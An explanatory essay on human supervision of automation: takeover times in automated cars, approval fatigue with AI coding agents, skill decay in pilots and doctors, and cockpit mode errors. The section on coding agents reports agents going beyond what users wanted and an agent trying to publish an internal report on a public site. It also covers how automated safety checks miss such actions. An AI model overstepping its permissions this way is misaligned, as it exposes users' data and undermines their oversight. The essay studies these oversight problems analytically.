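Some cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, but the driver has to take over when the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sat in a simulator with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, often reading or using a phone. The researchers then sounded an alert or staged a hazard, and measured how long the volunteer took to brake, steer or press a button.

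The studies produced 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest coming from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of what causes a delay.

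| Condition | Compared with | Average increase in takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | 1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | Not using one | 1.33 seconds |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 second |
| No takeover request | Takeover request | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading | No task | 0.29 seconds |
| Alert on a display only* | Audible alert | 1.41 seconds |
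| Eyes closed* | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

The estimated effect of a handheld device is smaller, a little over half a second, in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences among all the studies, but Zhang and colleagues found the effect with all three of their methods. Another meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, also found slower takeovers when an activity occupied the driver's hands or blocked the view of the road. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

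Practice may make the published averages understate how long drivers take to respond. Drivers responded about a second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver who has not had to take over in months is like someone facing a first takeover. The averages also leave out people who never responded. On the other hand, a simulator poses no danger, which may make people slower to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers.

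Drivers take longer to respond when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to drivers having less reason to hurry, not to their being less capable. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking the wheel, steps they skip when they are about to hit something. If the lognormal curve's median comes from unhurried drivers, the curve may therefore underestimate the chance of a timely response when the budget is short. It would not measure how good that hurried response was.

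Drivers who take over quickly often do it badly. Several of the studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Reaction time is also measured only up to the driver's first input, when the car may still be far from stable. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a study of how long drivers take to stabilise the car, cites earlier work showing that reaction time alone is not enough to judge the quality of a takeover. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may have acted before finishing the diagnosis.

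Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into the takeover time and a buffer after it. They subtracted the takeover times from the budgets recommended by ten earlier studies. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, so most of the recommended budget came after the driver's first input. These averages are a rough guide, because some of the studies judged success by safety and others partly by comfort or efficiency. In a more direct test of four buffers, from 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions to the level the researchers had set.

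More time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline slowly, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They have not yet fitted this relationship to data. The decline also depends largely on how they define a good result, which includes the driver's experience as well as safety. In the studies they cite, the safety benefit of extra time mostly levelled off.

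Average response times are a poor guide to accidents, which depend on the slowest responses. Across the studies, Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers will be. But they warn that their data cannot establish a safe time budget, since a crash may involve a driver who was asleep and took far longer to respond than anyone in the experiments.

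### Attention spread over many decisions

A driver usually has to respond to one request at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, may face hundreds of requests in a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The prompt waits for an answer, so users have as much time as they want to think, but they run short of attention because they have to divide it among all the prompts and their own work. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

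Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how well people use these prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text was different, so approval did no harm.

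The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. Fatigue plausibly explains the decline, but Anthropic did not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also explains only part of the problem, since people missed about five in six dangerous commands even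 early in a session.

The prompt showed every tester the formal option of clicking "no", but most of them could not use it reliably. Noticing and diagnosing were the weak steps, since clicking the button takes no skill and works immediately.

Anthropic was justifying a product change. From 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and it advertised that teams using the mode completed more work. It designed the test, chose the commands and published the results itself. The result reflects badly on manual prompts, which had been Anthropic's own default until then, but it is also the result that best supported the change.

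The design leaves other doubts. Testers with no stake in the code may have been less careful than developers guarding their own files, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the check to catch. Hughes reported that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In many of these, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Hughes wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the testers.

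Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

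Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, but it did not always prevent serious harm.

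### Approving less and interrupting more

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times.

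Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it needs redirecting. On this view, approving everything automatically can be a sensible way to save attention for when it is needed. A skilled plant operator who makes few but well-judged adjustments does something similar.

The figures do not show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Someone who has stopped approving individual steps has few ways to correct the agent other than interrupting it, so interruptions would probably rise even if users were no more vigilant. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user had enough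 help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. People who found the agent hard to control may also have given up long before their 750th session.

Users also have limited time to interrupt an agent. An agent waits at a prompt while the user thinks, but one that is already running can delete a file before the user has read the command. This matters less if the user can undo the action later, for example by restoring the file from a backup. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, which suggests that a late interruption is often good enough. But the company used its own model to make that estimate and could not see everything its customers' systems did, and the irreversible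 actions are the ones users most need to stop in time.

The August experiment measured how often people catch a dangerous command when prompted about it, and the February data show how often they interrupt unprompted. Neither measures the chance that an experienced user watching an agent work will stop a dangerous action in time.

### Fewer, larger decisions

If people lose control because their attention is limited, asking them to make fewer decisions might restore some control. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reported that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

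The lognormal curve gives a rough idea of how much grouping decisions could help. If a user has ten minutes to review an agent's work, 100 prompts get 6 seconds each. If judging a prompt properly takes a median of 10 seconds, with σ again at 0.6, the user will finish judging only about 20 per cent of them. If five plans replace the 100 prompts, each plan gets two minutes. The user will then finish judging about 88 per cent of the plans if the median time needed is one minute, but only about 20 per cent if it is 200 seconds. Grouping decisions therefore helps only if a plan is quicker to judge than all the prompts it replaces. These inputs are again illustrative.

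The rejection rates fit this idea but cannot confirm it. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. This is useful control, but it is different from spotting a danger. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands. A fair comparison would put a dangerous step into a plan and record how many people noticed it, as Anthropic did with a single command.

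Even a careful reader of the plan can miss a danger that only arises later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But agents do not always keep to their plans. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this. Approving plans gives people more say over what an agent sets out to do, but someone or something still has to watch how it does it.

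Auto mode roughly divides the work between an automated check, which reviews individual actions, and the user, who is prompted only when the agent needs a decision or the check has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The user gets a few prompts that probably matter instead of a stream of mostly pointless ones, but may not have been following the work when a prompt arrives. A user who hasn't been following has to reconstruct what the agent was doing before judging the request, much like Bainbridge's operator answering an alarm.

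Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should design agents with this problem in mind, adding pauses at important points and displays that help users regain their understanding of the task. They also want employers to rotate supervisors before their attention fades and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper does not test whether these measures work. A pause will help only if the user knows enough to use it well, and judging a whole plan takes more expertise than judging a single command.

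## Skill that decays when the machine does the work

More time helps operators only if they still know what to do with it. A tank operator who has not dealt with a bad batch by hand for five years may no longer recognise one, or may open the valve too little, even though the handle turns just as easily as before.

Employers have struggled for decades to maintain skills that people rarely use. According to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, the problem is especially common in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. How fast a skill fades depends partly on whether it is a hand skill, such as scanning instruments or moving controls smoothly, or a thinking skill, such as keeping track of a process, diagnosing faults or planning what to do next.

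### What airline pilots keep and lose

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their hand skills had held up surprisingly well, but their thinking skills had declined significantly.

Automation can leave airline pilots who fly regularly as short of practice at particular tasks as if they had not flown for months. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The researchers took away different parts of the automation in a NASA simulator and counted serious errors. Only two pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make, turned off. None practised navigating without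 the flight computer.

The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48. With full automation the figures were 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Navigating without the flight computer went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots avoided significant errors. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

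Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

The experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had not taken the same tests before they began using automation and there was no comparison group that had kept flying without it. Some of the tasks may be hard for any pilot. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the computer is navigating gradually lose the ability to follow it, but poor attention on the day could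 also explain the correlation.

Hand skills can fade too, at least by stricter standards. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 pilots from a European airline. The airline picked them at random, which avoided a sample of only confident volunteers. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to fly the approach by hand in gusty wind and low cloud. The table gives group averages from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same pilots.

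| Group | Age | Total flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal flight path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Age doesn't obviously explain the difference, since the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains.

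However, one fleet flew the Airbus A320 and the other the much heavier A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft. The results are good evidence that skill depends on practice, but not that automation removes enough practice to matter. Long-haul pilots land rarely because their flights are long, and they would land just as rarely in an aircraft with no autopilot.

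The loss was sometimes large enough for a pilot to fail a licensing test. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) measured 57 pilots, probably including many of the same people, against the limits used in those tests. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded at least one limit, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers.

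Pilots may not realise that their skills have faded. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate, although they had rated their own skills highly. Operators who overestimate their skills have little reason to ask for more practice, and may take over from a machine when they should leave it alone.

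### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate for doctors of all skill levels in a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

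*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to an AI tool performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

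On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent without it but lower than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had achieved before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

The main comparison is between two periods, so it is not randomised even though the AI days were chosen at random. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The detection rate also fell furthest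 at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those earlier rates had been high by chance.

Three months is a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to rely on the AI and become less motivated and focused without it. Doctors who have stopped looking carefully and doctors who have forgotten what to look for both have less control they can use, but they need different remedies.

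A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed a Japanese centre for three years after the centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had high detection rates before AI arrived kept a higher rate in colonoscopies without it, while the others showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal".

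Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different concern about the Japanese data. Doctors working without AI had found more invasive cancers, 31 compared with 16, and Henry and East suggested that the AI might be distracting doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues, in *Reply to Henry and East*, said the cancers were large and unlikely to be missed, so differences between the patients were a more plausible cause. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows whether finding extra adenomas with AI prevents cancers, so the detection rate may be an imperfect measure of the skill that matters most. Okumura and colleagues also said that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods to support a definite conclusion.

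In both countries, doctors still performed about half of the colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so they continued to practise unaided. Neither study can show what would happen to doctors who used the tool every time for years and then lost it. Their situation would be closer to that of Bainbridge's operator, who rarely controls the plant by hand.

### Skills that never form

A skill can fade only if the operator once had it. All 16 of Casner's pilots had trained extensively in flying by hand before they relied on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to pilots with less of that training. Bainbridge's concern about later generations of plant operators also applies to such pilots.

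*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software developers completed tasks with a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, that was new to them. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code for them.

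Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random, so their experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of pilots and doctors. But they measured learning from a single short session, so they cannot show whether the gap would last or whether the developers would have caught up after months of using the library. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to a skill someone has already mastered.

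Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use AI agents for unfamiliar tasks may never gain the knowledge they need to supervise those agents. They note that even experienced developers rely too heavily on an agent when it works in a programming language they don't know well. Refresher sessions are unlikely to be enough for people who never learned the task, because they have no skill to refresh. They need the full training that earlier operators received, much of it on the job.

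### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Organisations can decide how much practice and training to provide, so the loss of skill is partly a choice. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model that choice mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). In their model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that occasionally becomes unavailable.

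In the model, the checker and the staff's expertise both provide evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. The total determines d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. If the staff wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work, their chance of catching an error is

P = Φ(d′ − 1.645), where d′² = b + K + G

Here b is the evidence available to people without special training, K is what the staff's expertise adds, and G is what the checker adds, which is zero when the checker fails. Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the formula for response times.

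Suppose b is 0.25 and K is 2.46, two values from Gan and Gan's illustration. With no checker, the staff catch 50 per cent of errors, and one more unit of expertise would raise that to 61 per cent. With a weak checker, for which G is 2.25, the extra unit raises detection from 72 to 79 per cent. With a strong one, for which G is 16, it raises detection only from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent. The better the checker, the fewer errors remain for skilled staff to catch, so the organisation gains less from maintaining their skill.

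The organisation can maintain expertise by having staff do some routine work unaided or by paying for separate training. Without either, expertise falls by 15 per cent each period. Gan and Gan calculated the mix that would minimise the organisation's expected costs, assuming that its managers know skills fade and that it bears all the harm from errors it misses. The table shows the result after the checker has been working for a long time.

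| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Expertise (K) | Errors caught while checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation misses 0.7 per cent of errors with the strong checker, and 78.5 per cent as soon as the checker fails. People with no special training would miss 87.4 per cent. Staff are still available to take over, so auditors who checked only whether the organisation had human reviewers would find nothing wrong.

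Choosing the strong checker can still be sensible. Gan and Gan simulated long histories in which the checker was unavailable a fifth of the time. Overall, the organisation with the strong checker missed 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strong checker missed more errors, at 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent.

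The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real organisation. The result depends on human expertise substituting for the checker's evidence. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, which would give an organisation a reason to keep more expertise. Even in this model, expertise and checking can reinforce each other if detection is poor and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms. The result also requires human skill to be useful while the checker is working. If staff mattered only when the checker failed, making it more accurate would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, although making it fail less often would.

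Gan and Gan cite the studies of pilots and colonoscopies as evidence that unaided performance can weaken under automation. They acknowledge that none of those studies tests the whole chain from better automation to less practice to worse unaided performance.

### Retraining takes time

The organisations in the table recover fairly quickly because, in the model, new training starts to help in the next period. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that staff need an expertise of 1 to meet a target, lose 10 per cent of their remaining expertise each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails.

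An organisation that starts with exactly 1 meets the target at the first decision, but its expertise then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of expertise survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the organisation must start with at least

required expertise / q^(L − 1)

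With the same rate of loss and a lag of eight periods, it would need 2.09, more than twice what the job requires. It would need less if trainees are already due to qualify, if working unaided quickly restores skill, or if the checker returns sooner.

A promise to retrain people when the machine fails therefore does not help them with the decisions they have to make before they are retrained. A software company may be able to postpone those decisions, but the tank operator has ten minutes and must rely on whatever skill they had when the shift began.

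### Training in place of routine practice

Operators may not need to do routine work by hand to stay skilled. A simulator can safely present a greater number of rare faults in an afternoon than an operator would meet in a career. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues that found simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators could help pilots maintain their thinking skills.

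Training works best when operators practise the skill they will need on cases like those they will face. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than those who had not. Sixteen pilots are too few for a conclusive result, but Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures without teaching pilots to handle abnormal events in general.

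The number of training sessions is also a poor guide to skill. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 57 pilots who all had four simulator sessions a year, yet the long-haul captains flew less accurately than the first officers. The captains' last two sessions had focused on executive decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The captains' results therefore do not show that simulators fail to preserve manual flying skills.

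Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots could preserve their thinking skills by following the computer's work more actively. This would be cheaper than extra simulator time, but they doubt how well it can work, because people find it hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails.

Routine practice reduces the speed and output that an organisation gains from automation. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the first units of expertise cost much less to produce through training than through practice, although training becomes more expensive as the organisation does more of it. As the checker improves, the organisation therefore gives up practice and keeps some training. With a strong checker, however, it buys very little training, because additional skill has almost no value on an ordinary day.

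If a regulator required every organisation to keep enough expertise to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker failed, those with the weak and medium checkers would pay nothing extra, because they already meet that standard. The requirement would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the strong checker. An organisation might reasonably decline to pay this if failures were rare and the errors did limited harm. It might also have cheaper protection, such as a second checker or the option of suspending work. Accepting more false alarms would also help. If the staff could wrongly reject 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors when the strong checker first failed, up from 21.5 per cent.

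These reasons are weaker when an error must be corrected immediately or when other people suffer the consequences. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm keeps an expertise of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23 instead of 50 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. Rules that require airline pilots and reactor operators to have recent practice limit how far their employers can economise in this way. But even well-practised operators can choose the wrong action if they do not know what the machine is doing.

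## Machine state the operator cannot see

Suppose the tank operator spots the bad batch in time, remembers what to do and turns the handle to open the valve fully. Nothing happens, because the console is still in automatic mode and the handle works only in manual. The operator has made a mode error, an action that suits one mode of a machine while the machine is in another.

A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a NASA report on airline cockpits, describes an aircraft in which pilots set the descent on a single display, either as a speed or as an angle. On that display, a descent of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet a minute,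 so a pilot who misread the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

### More modes to keep track of

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots use the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. It gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude, such as choosing a vertical speed, selecting a mode called level change or letting the computer follow a descent they programmed earlier. Pilots have to know how each mode behaves, how to switch smoothly between modes and which one is active. Option counting would ignore these demands and treat each extra method as a gain.

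The number of states can grow much faster than the number of controls. A machine with five independent on-off settings has 32 possible states, and a sixth setting doubles that to 64. These counts are upper limits on what an operator has to track, since many of the states may never occur or make no practical difference.

Some machines also change mode without a command. Early research on mode errors concerned word processors and other simple devices that did nothing until the user acted, so users could in principle work out the mode by remembering what they had done. A flight management system changes mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when it climbs or descends so steeply that its speed leaves the target range. Pilots who are still relying on the previous mode can then make an error by doing nothing.

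These automatic changes can also alter what a pilot's next action does. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally, the pilot would also have had to pull a knob to start a descent with the engines at idle. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and had entered another mode, in which selecting the altitude alone started the descent. The crew did not discover what had happened until 10 seconds before impact.

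Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about such surprises to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They gave 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded and 38 of confusion about how the computer planned climbs and descents. One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to catch up.

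Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how common they are.

### Testing what pilots know

Sarter and Woods next tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six had nearly finished training on it. Most handled the routine tasks without difficulty.

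Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary.

The pilots were describing what they would do. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the throttles to move would be ready to hold them.

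Only three of the 20 pilots could name all three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. This can matter when air traffic control suddenly tells a crew to turn away from other aircraft. One crew in the survey had received such an instruction, found that neither of the modes they selected would engage, and finally turned off all the automatic flight systems.

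Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode to follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experienced pilots also used only some of the modes, which limited how much they had to track. For one task at low altitude, 13 of the 14 chose a simple method, while five of the six trainees chose a more elaborate one that kept them looking at a keyboard.

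Using few modes is sensible, but it does not protect pilots from modes that the computer enters by itself. It can also leave them unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot commented after the experiment.

Better displays can solve only part of the problem, because a pilot who reads the mode correctly may still not know what the automation will do. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review of two decades of research, Sarter names poor feedback and an inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* likewise distinguishes misidentifying the current mode from failing to understand how it behaves.

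Sarter and Woods suggested better displays and training, and also fewer and simpler modes. They acknowledged that customers' varied demands make it difficult for designers to reduce and simplify modes. Removing a mode can never increase a pilot's power on a monotone measure, but it may make the remaining modes easier to use correctly.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

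The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, the autopilot began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the pilot flying nor the two colleagues monitoring the approach noticed the change.

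At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but its engines were still at idle, so it kept slowing. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too slow and too low. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, by which point the aircraft could no longer do so.

Until then, the pilots had been able to add power by hand. They could also have turned off both flight director displays, which would have restored automatic speed control, with the autothrottle holding 137 knots. One pilot did switch the flight directors during the approach, but the two were never off at the same time.

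The hidden mode only partly explains the crash, because the pilots could have noticed the falling airspeed on their instruments without knowing about HOLD. The NTSB included the pilots' poor monitoring and their delay in climbing away in the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors fatigue and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

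The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reported that Boeing blamed the pilots alone and said the autothrottle had worked properly, while the airline blamed both. An autothrottle can work as its designers intended and still surprise a trained pilot. In an article published by Informa Markets, a writer who took part in the investigation recalls the head of 777 training at a large US airline saying that, before the crash, pilots had not understood this feature well. Four years later, the writer asked another 777 captain about it and got the wrong answer. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the misunderstanding was not confined to one crew.

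### What empowerment makes of a hidden mode

In an invented example, a device has two buttons, labelled "up" and "down", and a mode the operator cannot see. A coin toss before each press decides whether the mode is on, and when it is, the buttons swap effects. Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from button to sensor reading, depends on who learns the mode and when.

If the operator sees the mode before pressing, they can always move the device whichever way they want, and the capacity is 1 bit.

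If nothing ever reveals the mode, the device goes up half the time after either button. Sensors that register only the movement therefore give an observer no information about which button the operator pressed. In the formula for mutual information, p(s | a) and p(s) are both 1/2, so every term contains log₂ 1, which is zero, and the capacity is 0 bits.

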